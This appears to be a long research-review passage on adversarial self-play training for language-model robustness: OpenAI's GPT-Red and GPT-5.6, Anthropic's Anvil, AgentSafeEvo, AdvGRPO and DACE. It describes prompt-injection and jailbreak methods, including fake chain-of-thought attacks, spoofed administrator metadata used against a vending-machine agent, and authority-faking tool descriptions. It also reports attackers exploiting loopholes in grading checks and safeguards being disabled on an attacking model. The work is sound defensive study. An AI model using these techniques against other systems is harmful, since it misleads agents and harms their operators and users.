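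Direct injections often have simpler, symmetric rewards. A program checks whether the defender followed the higher-priority instruction. If it did, the defender gets the reward; otherwise, the attacker does. For jailbreaks, a rubric scores how close the defender's response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The attacker is trained to raise this score and the defender to lower it.

Two filters prevent the attacker from earning jailbreak rewards too easily. One rejects attacks that already contain the harmful material and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it. The other rejects conversations that no real user would plausibly have. GPT-Red has been trained less on jailbreaks, images and multi-turn conversations than on text injections, so its results are mainly evidence about text injections.

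Programmatic checks also have loopholes. In one direct-injection task, the system message banned emojis, symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the program marked as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this. In another task, the defender had to write valid JSON, a structured data format, and the attacker asked for so many nested levels that the defender was likely to lose track of the brackets. These wins come from faults in the check or limits in the defender's skill, so the attacker's success rate in training is not purely a measure of how insecure the defender is.

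### Learning attackers against frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues studied self-play in smaller controlled experiments on IH-Challenge. The attacker was a "helpful-only" model, without the usual training to refuse, and the defender was one of the smaller GPT-5-series models. As the two models trained together, the attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another.

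Simple attempts to override the system message appeared early. More complex attacks appeared only later, including the "fake chain of thought", in which the injected text imitates the defender's private reasoning. The defender then treats the planted instruction as its own conclusion. Strategies in hide-and-seek progressed similarly, from forts to ramps.

The main experiment compared defenders that trained against three kinds of attacker:

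- a frozen language model with instructions to attack
- the same kind of frozen model with the tool for testing drafts
- an attacker that learned through self-play

The defender facing the learning attacker improved fastest and became the most robust on held-out direct injections. This is close to a fair test of co-training, because a frozen attacker with the tool can also adapt to the current defender. But the experiment covers only direct injections and one pairing of fairly small models.

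The result favours learning attackers more than the AdvGame and MAGIC results do. In AdvGame, an attacker that never improved produced most of the safety gain, and in MAGIC, a frozen attacker produced a safer but less helpful defender. The difference may be because OpenAI's defender started out much harder to beat. A frozen attacker would then run out of successful attacks sooner, leaving the defender with little to learn.

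When saved versions of the attacker and defender were matched against each other, later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender. This suggests that the attacker was not just cycling through the same strategies. Wallace and colleagues also trained attackers against a fixed defender. These did better than co-trained attackers against the defender they had trained on but worse against others, and they were more likely to settle on a single strategy. The paper mentions this comparison but doesn't show the data.

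### Why several defenders kept attacks varied

Attack collapse also occurred in OpenAI's preliminary self-play runs, in which the attacker faced a single learning defender. Adding defenders with different strengths made it less rewarding for the attacker to rely on a narrow set of attacks. The example below uses invented success rates to illustrate why.

| Attack | Defender A | Defender B | Defender C |
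|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as an administrator | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Telling a story | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Imitating the defender's reasoning | 10% | 10% | 60% |

An attacker that trains only against A does best by posing as an administrator every time. If it faces all three defenders equally often, each of the three attacks succeeds only 27% of the time on average. An attacker that first tests which defender it faces and then picks the matching attack succeeds 60% of the time. Training against all three therefore rewards the attacker for keeping all three attacks and learning how to choose between them.

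This works only if the defenders have different weaknesses. If posing as an administrator succeeded 60% of the time against all three, the attacker would gain nothing by testing the defender first. Wallace and colleagues therefore stress the value of including models that are highly robust to different types of attack.

In one demonstration, an early version of GPT-Red trained against nine frozen defenders. The researchers then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. Many did not transfer, which is good evidence that the attacker was tailoring its attacks to each defender. Because the defenders were frozen, the attacks differed because the defenders differed from one another, not because they improved during the run.

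The test is weaker evidence of how varied the attacks were against any single defender, because an attacker that mostly used one attack against each of the nine could produce the same result. Wallace and colleagues report that attempts varied widely even in the same environment, but they base this on reading examples rather than on a measurement.

### From GPT-Red's training to GPT-5.6's

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, a publicly released model. This training was separate from the game in which GPT-Red learned. According to OpenAI's announcement, GPT-Red had already finished training when it generated the injections for GPT-5.6. The table shows which models were learning at each point.

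| Training run | Attacker | Defenders | What learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play experiment on IH-Challenge | Helpful-only model | A smaller GPT-5-series model | Both |
| Demonstration with nine defenders | Early GPT-Red | Nine models | The attacker |
| Final GPT-Red run | GPT-Red, starting from GPT-5.5 | Past models, up to and including GPT-5.5 | The attacker and an unspecified set of defenders |
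| GPT-5.6's robustness training | Finished GPT-Red | GPT-5.6 | The defender |

In their general description of GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues say that the defenders train at the same time as the attacker. For the final run, they list past models as defenders but do not say which of them also trained. It is therefore unclear how much of GPT-Red's skill came from opponents that improved during that run and how much from a large, varied set of fixed ones.

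GPT-5.6 trained against an attacker that was no longer learning. The controlled experiment doesn't establish how well this should work, because its frozen attackers had only instructions and tools, while GPT-Red had already learned from extensive self-play. A finished attacker is much easier to use in training a commercial model, because OpenAI can add its attacks to the many other tasks in the training mix without synchronizing the training of two large models.

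Over several product generations, though, the process resembles alternating rounds. OpenAI trained a series of weaker predecessors to GPT-Red and used their attacks to train each new production model, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper and GPT-5.3 according to the announcement. GPT-Red then trained against models up to GPT-5.5, some of which had learned from those earlier attackers. OpenAI plans to continue with stronger versions of GPT-Red and expects each more robust GPT model to be a better opponent for the next attacker.

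### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI recreated the scenarios of a public indirect prompt injection challenge held in late 2025, which Dziemian and colleagues described in 2026. The scenarios and the attackers' goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, and the defender was GPT-5.1. OpenAI reported in its announcement that GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

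Part of this gap comes from GPT-Red's ability to test and revise its attacks. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the defender, and considerably better when it had the testing tool. GPT-Red did better still, even with the same number of tool calls, so its training also helped. OpenAI does not say how many attempts were behind the 84% and 13% figures, and a difference in attempts could account for some of the gap.

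Wallace and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general. People might find scenarios or kinds of attack that it would miss. The challenge gave both sides the scenario and the goal, so it didn't test how well they choose their own, which may be where people have the greatest advantage.

GPT-Red also attacked a deployed agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, talks to customers on Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red practised on a simulation before attacking the real agent. It achieved all three of its goals, which were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The successful attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

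A smaller test compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, giving both the same tools. Each made three separate runs at extracting data from a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini in ten scenarios. They progressed at a similar rate on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding successful attacks on the harder ones. Training therefore seems to matter most once an untrained attacker with good tools stops finding successful attacks.

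### What the GPT-5.6 results measure

OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 in several ways, and the percentages do not all count the same thing.

| Test | Quantity measured | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and a whole domain | Average rate at which the defender succeeds | Above 50%, and up to 89% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red on the challenge scenarios | Share of attempts that succeed | Below 4% |
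| Recorded human attacks from the challenge | Share of attacks that the defender resists | 100%, after correcting one grading error |
| Fake chain-of-thought attacks | Share of attacks that the defender resists | 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Share of attacks that succeed | 0.05% |

GPT-Red's 84% against GPT-5.1 is the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, while the figure below 4% for GPT-5.6 is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, so comparing them exaggerates the improvement. If every attempt had an independent 4% chance, an attacker would break a scenario 34% of the time with ten attempts and 84% of the time with 45. Real attempts are not independent, and the successes may cluster in a few weak scenarios. Wallace and colleagues do find steady improvement across successive models, starting with GPT-5.3, when they measure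 by attempts. Their test left out the additional safeguards around a deployed model, which would make attacks harder.

The hardest tests of GPT-5.6 used attacks held out of its training. Wallace and colleagues ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked on a defender, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out one dataset from each broad kind of task and all the attacks on coding agents. Robustness still rose to more than 50% on every one of these tests, and to 89% on the best, so the training generalised beyond the attacks it included. But many attacks still succeeded, even allowing for errors and ambiguous cases in the grading.

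The most dramatic result is the change from 5.2% to 95.9%, which means that the failure rate on fake chain-of-thought attacks fell from 94.8% to 4.1%. An early version of GPT-Red had discovered this class of attack, and OpenAI then used its attackers' output to train later models. The result is therefore strong evidence that OpenAI could fix a serious weakness after finding it, but weaker evidence about weaknesses that its attackers have not found.

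It also compares GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.6, which differ in much more than GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.1 already had substantial robustness training, but several generations of other changes separate the two models. OpenAI's announcement gives a closer comparison, in which GPT-5.6 Sol had one-sixth as many failures on the hardest direct-injection benchmark as the best production model from four months earlier. That model also differed in other ways and was probably trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors. Isolating the effect of GPT-Red's attacks would require training GPT-5.6 twice, once with them and once without, and Wallace and colleagues report no such pair.

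Another limitation is that GPT-Red both supplied attacks for GPT-5.6's training and served as the main attacker in its tests. The tests were adaptive, since GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, but GPT-Red's parameters came from training against models up to GPT-5.5. In Go and in SEAS, defenders that usually beat older attackers did much worse against newly trained ones. The equivalent test here would train GPT-Red further against GPT-5.6.

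The recorded human attacks provide some independent evidence, as does Tensor Trust, an outside benchmark of attacks that people wrote in an online game. GPT-5.6 did better than GPT-5.1 on that benchmark too. However, these attackers were not responding to GPT-5.6, so a perfect score on their attacks cannot show how well they would do if they could practise on it.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that stronger attacks, designed to adapt to each defence, got past published defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues cite it in arguing against fixed sets of attacks, and Milad Nasr is an author of both papers.

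*A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) found a similar pattern in more recent models. It used four families of automated jailbreak on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if a majority of three judge models agreed. Both models resisted most attacks. Fixed methods of disguising a request almost never worked, and most of the remaining failures came from attacks that revised themselves repeatedly. The study tested jailbreaks on another developer's models, so it is not direct evidence of how well GPT-5.6 resists injections, but it does support testing with attackers that can respond to the model.

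OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's ordinary capabilities were unaffected and that dedicated tests of over-refusal found no sign of a problem, but its announcement gives no figures. There is some reason to expect these results, since the defenders in GPT-Red's training had to complete their tasks to earn the full reward. Without figures, it is hard to compare these results with the increases in refusal that AdvGame and other smaller systems produced.

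### Anvil: a strong attacker apparently without attack training

Unlike GPT-Red, Anthropic's Anvil, announced in November 2026, relies on an existing model's abilities. 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anvil runs many separate Claude sessions that attack a target model and its safety classifiers in parallel. Researchers can suggest initial strategies, such as spreading a request over several messages. Each session then adjusts its approach to the target's responses.

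This description does not mention updating the attacker's parameters. Anvil generally succeeds more often when a stronger Claude model runs it, which is consistent with an attacker that relies on general reasoning and good tools. Anvil therefore appears closer to the frozen attacker with a testing tool in OpenAI's experiment than to GPT-Red, although it may have had some specialised training that the news report does not mention.

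The tools alone may have made a large difference. Anvil succeeded on 118 of 124 cybersecurity tasks, while Anthropic's previous automated system succeeded on 75 with a similar budget. The older system could rewind a conversation and try again, but it could not probe the classifier's scores and had fewer ways to explore complicated strategies.

Anvil also outperformed people under comparable conditions. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* compares an automated system with past participants in the company's bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding weaknesses. The update doesn't name Anvil, but its figures match those in the news report. The test used eight questions about biological weapons and three generations of classifiers, making 24 combinations. The system found a more serious jailbreak than the best human submission in 23 of them and an equally serious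 one in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, compared with weeks to months for the bounties.

Both results show that giving a capable model feedback from its target can make it a far more efficient attacker than people working by hand. They don't show whether Anvil or GPT-Red is the better attacker, because Anthropic compared the severity of each side's best jailbreak, whereas OpenAI counted the scenarios in which an injection succeeded. The targets and human testers also differed.

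People still found attacks that Anvil missed. According to 智东西, Anthropic sampled the human and automated attacks on its biological classifiers and had Claude sort them into 54 strategies. People and Anvil both used 30 of these, only people used 18, and only Anvil used 6. Anvil scored higher on average on 21 of the 30 shared strategies. These results fit Wallace and colleagues' caution that an automated attacker can be much better at carrying out attacks while exploring a narrower range of them.

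Anthropic had to disable the attacking model's own safeguards to get these results. When left on, the safeguards blocked 97% of the test sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Self-RedTeam's Llama attacker had a milder version of this problem.

*Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (Skye and Eam, 2026) describes Anvil as a system in which Claude both searches for jailbreaks and designs better safeguards. 智东西 reports that in one case, Anthropic used Anvil to improve classifiers that stop people from extracting a model's hidden reasoning. The classifiers change in response to the attacks, but this isn't co-training in the sense used here, because the attacker apparently stays the same apart from what it learns within a session.

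Skye and Eam tried a related idea on a much smaller scale. They asked a coding agent based on GPT-6.1 Sol to restore the safety of a Gemma model whose refusals had been removed. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote training examples, fine-tuned the model, checked its score and tried again. On held-out questions, harmful assistance fell from 470 of 663 judgments to 1, but refusals of benign requests rose from 0 of 348 to 25. That increase of about seven percentage points exceeded the experiment's limit of five, even though the agent had selected a version that met the limit on the development questions.

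In Anthropic's tests of its reasoning classifiers, the measured improvement depended on the attacker. When researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks, the share that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4% as the classifiers improved. When Anvil could adapt, the newer classifiers only raised the number of requests it needed. The number needed for half of its sessions to extract a substantial amount of hidden reasoning rose from 2,631 to 9,003 against Opus 5.5, and from 1,254 to 3,764 against Fable 5.1.

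Anthropic also found that, in real traffic, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning fell from 18.6% to 8.1% for Opus 5 and from 33.8% to 0% for Fable 5.1. It does not attribute the whole improvement to Anvil because it made other changes to its safeguards during the same period.

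## AgentSafeEvo and DACE: whether both sides keep improving

A defender that beats its attacker more often as training goes on may have become harder to attack in general, or it may only have adapted to that attacker. AgentSafeEvo, released in October 2026, tests this by matching attackers and defenders from different stages of training, and finds that both sides improve. DACE, released in November 2026, starts from the diagnosis that attackers narrow onto a few tactics and defenders lose their resistance to old attacks. The research teams overlap, and MAGIC's first author, Xiaoyu Wen, worked on both.

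### An attacker that writes the whole task

*AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) trains agents that call tools over several turns. GPT-Red usually edits one tool response in an existing task, but AgentSafeEvo's attacker writes the entire task: the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool responses. Any of these can contain the attack. For example, a tool description can make an ordinary result look like official approval, or a tool response can contain a false claim that the agent acts on without checking. The training data covers six types of attack, including jailbreaks, misinformation, and direct and indirect injections.

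The attacker and the defender both start from Qwen3-8B. An ordinary model can't reliably write a consistent task of this kind, so the attacker first goes through supervised fine-tuning on about 10,000 adversarial and 10,000 benign examples. Joint training then repeats these steps.

1. The trainer picks a seed, which consists of a scenario, a harmful or benign intent, and a set of tools.
2. The attacker writes five tasks from the seed.
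3. The defender attempts each task eight times.
4. A judge, a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, reads each attempt and decides whether the defender stayed safe and whether it finished the legitimate part of the task.
5. GRPO updates both models from the same attempts.

Each of the judge's two decisions is worth +1 or −1, so the defender earns −2, 0 or 2 per attempt. A safe refusal earns 2 if the whole request is harmful, but refusing everything earns 0 if part of the request is legitimate. The attacker's reward for a task is the negative of the defender's average reward over the eight attempts.

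### Giving more weight to tasks with mixed results

The attacker does best with a task on which all eight attempts fail completely. The defender learns nothing from such a task, because GRPO gives identical rewards an advantage of zero. AgentSafeEvo therefore weights each task by the spread of the defender's rewards:

w = 1 + 0.5 × (σ − σ̄) / max|σ − σ̄|

Here σ is the standard deviation of the defender's eight rewards, σ̄ is the average σ over the tasks from the same seed, and the denominator is the largest difference from that average. The trainer multiplies both models' advantages by w. The table shows the calculation for an invented group of three tasks.

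| Defender's eight attempts | Attacker's reward | σ | Weight | Attacker's advantage before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fail completely | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | +1.34 | +0.67 |
| Four fail completely, four succeed | 0 | 2 | 1.30 | −0.27 | −0.35 |
| Two fail completely, six succeed | −1 | 1.73 | 1.20 | −1.07 | −1.28 |

The weighting halves the attacker's incentive to write more hopeless tasks. But a positive weight can't make a negative advantage positive, so the weighting also pushes the attacker harder away from the two tasks the defender could learn from.

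The weighting may also limit the effect of unsolvable tasks. The rewards include no check that a task is solvable, so the attacker can gain by leaving out information the defender needs. If the defender always fails such a task, the outcomes have no spread, and the weighting reduces the task's influence.

### Reading a table of every attacker against every defender

To find out whether each side had really improved, Wang and colleagues saved both models at several stages of training and ran a cross-play test. Each saved attacker wrote tasks from the same 100 seeds, which were not used in training, and every saved defender attempted all the tasks. The main result comes from pairing the earliest and latest attackers with the earliest and latest defenders.

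| | Starting defender | Final defender |
|---|---|---|
| Starting attacker | 55.81% | Below 49.82% |
| Final attacker | 92.59% | 49.82% |

Reading down a column keeps the defender fixed, so any change comes from the attacker. Against the starting defender, the attack success rate (ASR) rises from 55.81% to 92.59%. The defender improves too. Along the final attacker's row, where the attacks are fixed, ASR falls from 92.59% to 49.82%. On the diagonal, which compares opponents from the same stage, ASR falls by only 6 percentage points, so tracking only the current opponents during training would miss almost all of this progress.

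In AgentSafeEvo's table, later attackers beat every defender more often, and later defenders resist every attacker better. A defender that had only adapted to its latest opponent would instead do worse against some of the earlier ones, as in the rock-paper-scissors cycles.

The final defender has improved a great deal, but it is not secure, since it still fails about half the time against the final attacker. The table also covers only attackers from one line of training, with no separately trained attacker like those that exposed hidden weaknesses in Go programs.

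The attacker's progress carried over to models it never trained against, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of one small Qwen model. Its ASR rose from 43.7% to 80.7% on Llama 3.3 70B, from 12.3% to 22.5% on GPT-5, and also on the two other outside models tested.

### How much the learning attacker added

The comparison run used a frozen attacker that had the same fine-tuning and wrote new tasks throughout. The table shows averages over three runs. Agent-SafetyBench and MCP Security Bench test whether agents act safely with tools, ALFWorld sets goals in a simulated household, and ToolHop poses questions that take several dependent tool calls to answer.

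| Training | ASR on Agent-SafetyBench | ASR on MCP Security Bench | ALFWorld accuracy | ToolHop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 60.4% | 30.3% | 21.8% |
| Frozen attacker | 31.0% | 38.6% | 30.9% | 39.4% |
| Learning attacker, no weighting | 22.9% | 32.9% | 36.7% | 40.1% |
| Learning attacker with weighting | 17.8% | 31.3% | 43.7% | 48.0% |

On Agent-SafetyBench, training against a frozen attacker produced 58% of the total reduction, the attacker's learning 26% and the weighting 16%. On AgentDojo, which tests indirect injection, the frozen attacker produced nearly all of the reduction. ASR fell from 22.2% to 6.7% with a frozen attacker and to 6.2% with the full system. On AgentHarm, which consists of openly harmful tasks, the frozen attacker produced less than half of the reduction. The harm score fell from 50.4 to 30.0 with a frozen attacker and to 6.5 with the full system.

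The learning attacker also made the defender more capable, which did not happen in most of the earlier systems. The defender completed more of AgentDojo's tasks under attack (66.5%, against 61.4% with the frozen attacker), so it had not simply learned to refuse. Its function-calling accuracy stayed at about 66%. Hard tasks are probably good practice for an agent whether or not they contain an attack. But ALFWorld has only 109 tasks, so the 13-point gain there is less certain than the gain on ToolHop.

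Applying the weighting to the attacker alone gave the lowest ASR on Agent-SafetyBench, 14.1%, but ALFWorld accuracy fell to 29.1%, slightly below the untrained model's. Weighting both sides was somewhat less safe but gave much better performance on ordinary tasks.

To prevent cycling in ARLAS (2025), an earlier system for web agents, Zizhao Wang and colleagues trained the defender against all previous versions of the attacker. ARLAS's attacker wrote only the injected instructions, inside tasks that the trainer supplied. AgentSafeEvo's defender trained against only the current attacker and still improved against earlier ones, so training against old attackers is not always necessary. The AgentSafeEvo experiments don't include ARLAS, so they don't show whether doing so would have helped further.

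### Why a reward for success favours repetition

Cross-play measures how often attacks succeed and says nothing about how varied they are. An attacker rewarded only for success has no reason to keep several tactics. Suppose that posing as an administrator works 60% of the time and telling a story works 50% of the time. If a success earns 1 and the attacker impersonates with probability p, its average reward is

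0.6p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.1p

This is highest when p is 1. An attacker that uses each tactic half the time gets 0.55 instead of 0.60, and no part of the reward makes up the difference.

A KL penalty limits the narrowing but doesn't remove it. By the formula for the optimal model in RLHF, training multiplies the odds of impersonation by e^(0.1/β). An attacker that starts with even odds ends up impersonating 73% of the time at β = 0.1, and more than 99.99% of the time at β = 0.01.

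A learning defender should correct this, because once it pushes impersonation's success rate below 50%, stories get a higher reward. But the attacker at β = 0.01 now writes a story only about once in 22,000 attempts, so it will rarely receive that reward, and the defender will rarely train against stories. Attack collapse can therefore persist even when both sides are learning.

### AdvGRPO: a strong attacker with few tactics

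AdvGRPO, which Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft released in June 2026, shows how an attacker can become very effective while its tactics narrow. The attacker first learns to write single-message attacks against a frozen GPT-4.1 and can then learn to conduct multi-turn conversations. The researchers start co-training with the single-message attacker and alternate between updating the attacker and the defender every ten steps.

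The attacker learns more from the curriculum than a willingness to attack. Using a single message, an ordinary 14-billion-parameter Qwen model successfully attacked GPT-4.1 on 23.3% of harmful requests. A version with its refusals removed did no better, at 22.5%, while the trained attacker reached 79.1%.

AdvGRPO scores several qualities at once, such as how harmful the defender's answer is and how well the attacker's prompt follows its instructions. Adding the scores before normalising them can leave the one that varies least with almost no effect. Suppose two successful attacks score 0.9 for success and two failures score 0.1, while one attack in each pair scores 0.52 for its prompt and the other 0.48. If the prompt score has half the weight of the success score, GRPO would give the two successes advantages of 1.02 and 0.97, so the difference between their prompts would barely matter. AdvGRPO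 normalises each score separately, then adds them and normalises again, which gives 1.34 and 0.45, so the attacker learns from both scores. But separate normalisation also magnifies differences that are only noise in the judge's scoring.

Removing either feature raised the average ASR on WildJailbreak over three runs, from 21.8% to 32.1% without the curriculum and to 30.4% without separate normalisation. These averages are only weak evidence because results varied widely between runs when either feature was removed, with standard deviations of about 17 and 15 points respectively. The full method was more consistent, with a standard deviation of about 5 points.

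The attacks narrowed despite both features and two techniques for keeping word choices random. One technique, a bonus for randomness, reduced the overlap in wording between attacks from 0.42 to 0.30 and cut their success rate from 83.9% to 73.4%, but the attacker still set nearly every request in a fictional or professional scenario. The other technique left both variety and success almost unchanged.

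### DACE's grid of subjects and styles

*DACE* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2026) directly rewards variety in tactics. It uses a grid of 120 cells, which pairs 12 risk categories, such as privacy and non-violent crime, with 10 attack styles, such as role-play, false authority and deliberate misspelling. The attacker must declare which cell each attack belongs to before writing it.

DACE keeps an archive of successful attacks and measures how evenly they are spread over the grid, using entropy H. A new attack x in cell b earns a coverage bonus:

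bonus = max(0, (H with x added − H) / the largest such increase available from any cell)

Without the division, the bonus would shrink as training continued, because one more attack hardly changes the entropy of a large archive. The division keeps the bonus for an attack in the emptiest cell at about 1 throughout training. The trainer halves the bonus if the attack fails.

In the example with two tactics, suppose the archive holds 80 impersonations and 20 stories. Another impersonation would make the archive less even, so its bonus is 0 and its average reward stays at 0.6. A story earns a bonus of 1 when it succeeds and 0.5 when it fails. This bonus averages 0.75, which brings the story's average reward to 1.25. Training therefore strongly favors stories until the archive is more balanced.

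The attacker could in theory get an undeserved bonus by declaring an empty cell but writing an attack that belongs in a different one. Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier relabel 4,000 attacks at each of three stages, and its labels matched the declared cells 94% to 96% of the time. The disagreements did not cluster in the cells with the largest bonuses.

The grid measures tactics less directly than its size suggests, because 12 of its labels describe the subject of a request and only 10 describe the style. An attacker that used role-play for every subject would fill 12 cells with one tactic.

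### Remembering old attacks

DACE also tries to stop the defender from forgetting. Each defender batch contains 64 new attacks and 32 from the archive. The trainer has to choose which old attacks to replay, although it has tested most of them only a few times.

For each archived attack, DACE counts the replays that succeeded, s, and those that failed, f, and estimates the threat as

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

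An attack enters the archive with one success, so its estimate starts at 2/3. If the defender withstands the next replay, the estimate falls to 1/2. The estimate is the mean of a Beta distribution, whose standard deviation measures the uncertainty. One success in two trials and ten in twenty both give an estimate of 1/2, but the standard deviation is 0.22 after two trials and 0.10 after twenty.

The trainer chooses attacks by Thompson sampling, drawing a random value from each attack's distribution and replaying the 32 attacks with the highest values. This favours attacks known to be dangerous but sometimes selects uncertain ones too. Every round, the trainer also multiplies all the counts by 0.9, because evidence about an older defender is less informative about the current one. It deletes an attack once the estimate falls below 0.45 after enough trials.

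Safety Self-Play, the system described in *Be Your Own Red Teamer* and released in January 2026, has a simpler replay pool. It stores attacks that the defender failed to withstand and also requests for which the attacker failed to find a working attack. The priority of each item is

(1 − r) + c·√(ln N / (n + 1))

where r is the latest reward, n is how often the trainer has replayed the item, N is the number of items in the pool, and c is a constant. Low rewards and few replays both raise the priority. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, turning replay off raised the ASR of PAIR from 2.4% to 5.5%, and choosing the stored items without this formula gave 4.5%. The results for other models were less consistent.

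The two pools treat unreliable attacks differently. Suppose an attack still works 30% of the time. Safety Self-Play overwrites the stored reward after each replay and drops the item if the new reward is high enough, so a single refusal, which has a 70% chance, can remove the attack. DACE samples four responses per replay and counts the attack as successful if any of them is unsafe. The defender would produce four safe responses with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. DACE deletes the attack only if the defender does this twice in a row, and the chance of that is about 6%.

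DACE's estimates are still rough. Ten rounds of 15 defender steps each allow only 4,800 replays, and the archive can hold 4,000 attacks. If the archive is close to full, most estimates must be based on one or two trials.

### What coverage and replay each contributed

Yu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with each of the two mechanisms removed in turn. To check whether the defender retained what it had learned, they replayed 4,000 successful attacks from around step 100 of each run against that run's final defender.

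| Version | Grid cells filled by the end | Old attacks that still work | ASR on WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% |
| Without the coverage bonus | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% |
| Without replay | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Each mechanism mainly affects the problem it was meant to solve. Without the bonus, the attacks fill about a third of the grid, but the defender still resists old ones fairly well. Without replay, the attacks cover almost all of the grid, but more than three times as many old ones still work. Giving MAGIC's attacker the grid without a bonus for exploring it lowered its defender's ASR only from 19.8% to 19.3%. These are single runs, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

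The replay test doesn't quite prove that the defender forgot. All of the old attacks had succeeded at least once, so the defender may never have learned to resist the 24.5% that still work. The age of the attacks gives a stronger hint of forgetting. Without replay, attacks from around step 100 succeed more often than those from step 200 (20.1%) or step 300 (12.8%), even though older attacks came from a less experienced attacker and should be easier to resist. With replay, the three success rates are nearly equal.

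The bonus also seems to have kept the attacker strong. The researchers tested attackers from MAGIC and DACE on four models that neither had trained against. The untrained attacker succeeded 33.5% of the time on average. MAGIC's attacker reached 43.9% at step 150 but fell to 14.3% at step 300, worse than with no training, while DACE's rose from 63.5% to 67.7%. A defender that keeps winning against its co-trained attacker may therefore be facing an attacker that has become weaker.

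DACE's attacker also improves automated searches for attacks on much stronger models. Using it to write the attacks in AutoDAN-Turbo, a search method that builds up a library of tactics, raised the success rate from 6.9% to 15.0% on Claude Opus 4.8 and from 10.0% to 20.9% on GPT-5.5. With one attempt and no search, the attacker succeeded less than 4% of the time on either model.

DACE's attacks were much more varied than MAGIC's by one measure but only slightly more varied by another. In the last 15 steps, they filled 88% of the grid, compared with 46% for MAGIC, but many of those cells held very few attacks. DACE's attacks had the same entropy as attacks spread evenly over about 32 cells, compared with 29 for MAGIC. The final replay pool is much more balanced, at about 74 cells. The variety in the defender's training may therefore come from the archive as much as from the attacker's current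 output.

This distinction also helps explain why *Be Your Own Red Teamer* reports that self-play keeps attacks varied without a reward for diversity. Its measure, based on self-BLEU, compares the wording of attacks. AdvGRPO's attacker improved on the same kind of measure while repeating its tactics, so a good score doesn't rule out attack collapse.

### How robust DACE's defender is

Whether both sides keep improving depends heavily on the judge. Qwen3Guard supplied the reward during DACE's training and also scored its main results. DACE then rescored the same 7-billion-parameter models with two judges not used in training. The table gives the ASR on WildJailbreak.

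| Judge | Original model | MAGIC | DACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 70.1% | 19.8% | 6.8% |
| WildGuard | 86.3% | 46.7% | 25.7% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 26.2% | 25.7% |

Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the near-zero rates come from testing with the training judge, but say that DACE still leads MAGIC with a different judge. It does on most tests, but on this one the two are almost equal when GPT-4o is the judge. Attacks that adapt to the defender are better evidence of an advantage. With GPT-4o as the judge, PAIR succeeded on 17.8% of harmful requests against DACE and 25.3% against MAGIC, and on Llama the figures were 7.2% and 20.9%. DACE's defender also answered 99.4% of WildJailbreak's disguised benign requests, so it had not become safer by refusing more. X-Teaming's conversations still succeeded on 79.1% of harmful goals.

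DACE's cross-play table has the same orderly pattern as AgentSafeEvo's, with both sides improving against every fixed opponent. However, when attackers face defenders from the same round, only 1.56% to 3.44% of attacks succeed. That is 5 to 11 of HarmBench's 320 requests, so the trend is based on very few cases.

Another result suggests that some of the defender's strength is specific to its opponent. In the tests that GPT-4o judged, the untrained attacker beat DACE's defender 10.3% of the time and DACE's fully trained attacker beat it 5.3% of the time, although the trained attacker was about twice as effective as the untrained one against outside models. MAGIC's defender shows the same pattern, losing to the untrained attacker 10.5% of the time and to its own attacker 3.8%. Both defenders are better at resisting the attacks they practised on than simpler attacks they did not practise on.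 The researchers take the trained attacker's low success rate as evidence of a strong defence. This is partly right, but a defence that was equally strong against all attacks would not do worse against the weaker attacker.

### Why the two cases are compatible

AgentSafeEvo and DACE mostly measure different things, so they disagree less than they seem to about whether ordinary co-training works. AgentSafeEvo's table reports the average success of attackers and defenders, while DACE also tracks how many tactics the attacks cover and whether particular old attacks work again. An attacker that stopped using storytelling but raised the success rate of its impersonation attacks from 60% to 80% would look better against every defender in a cross-play table, even though its range of tactics had collapsed.

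The two papers' evidence on forgetting is also compatible. Even without replay, DACE's final defender withstood about three-quarters of the old attacks, all of which had once worked, so its average results would show progress. AgentSafeEvo's defender could likewise have improved on average against every earlier attacker while becoming weaker against a minority of their attacks.

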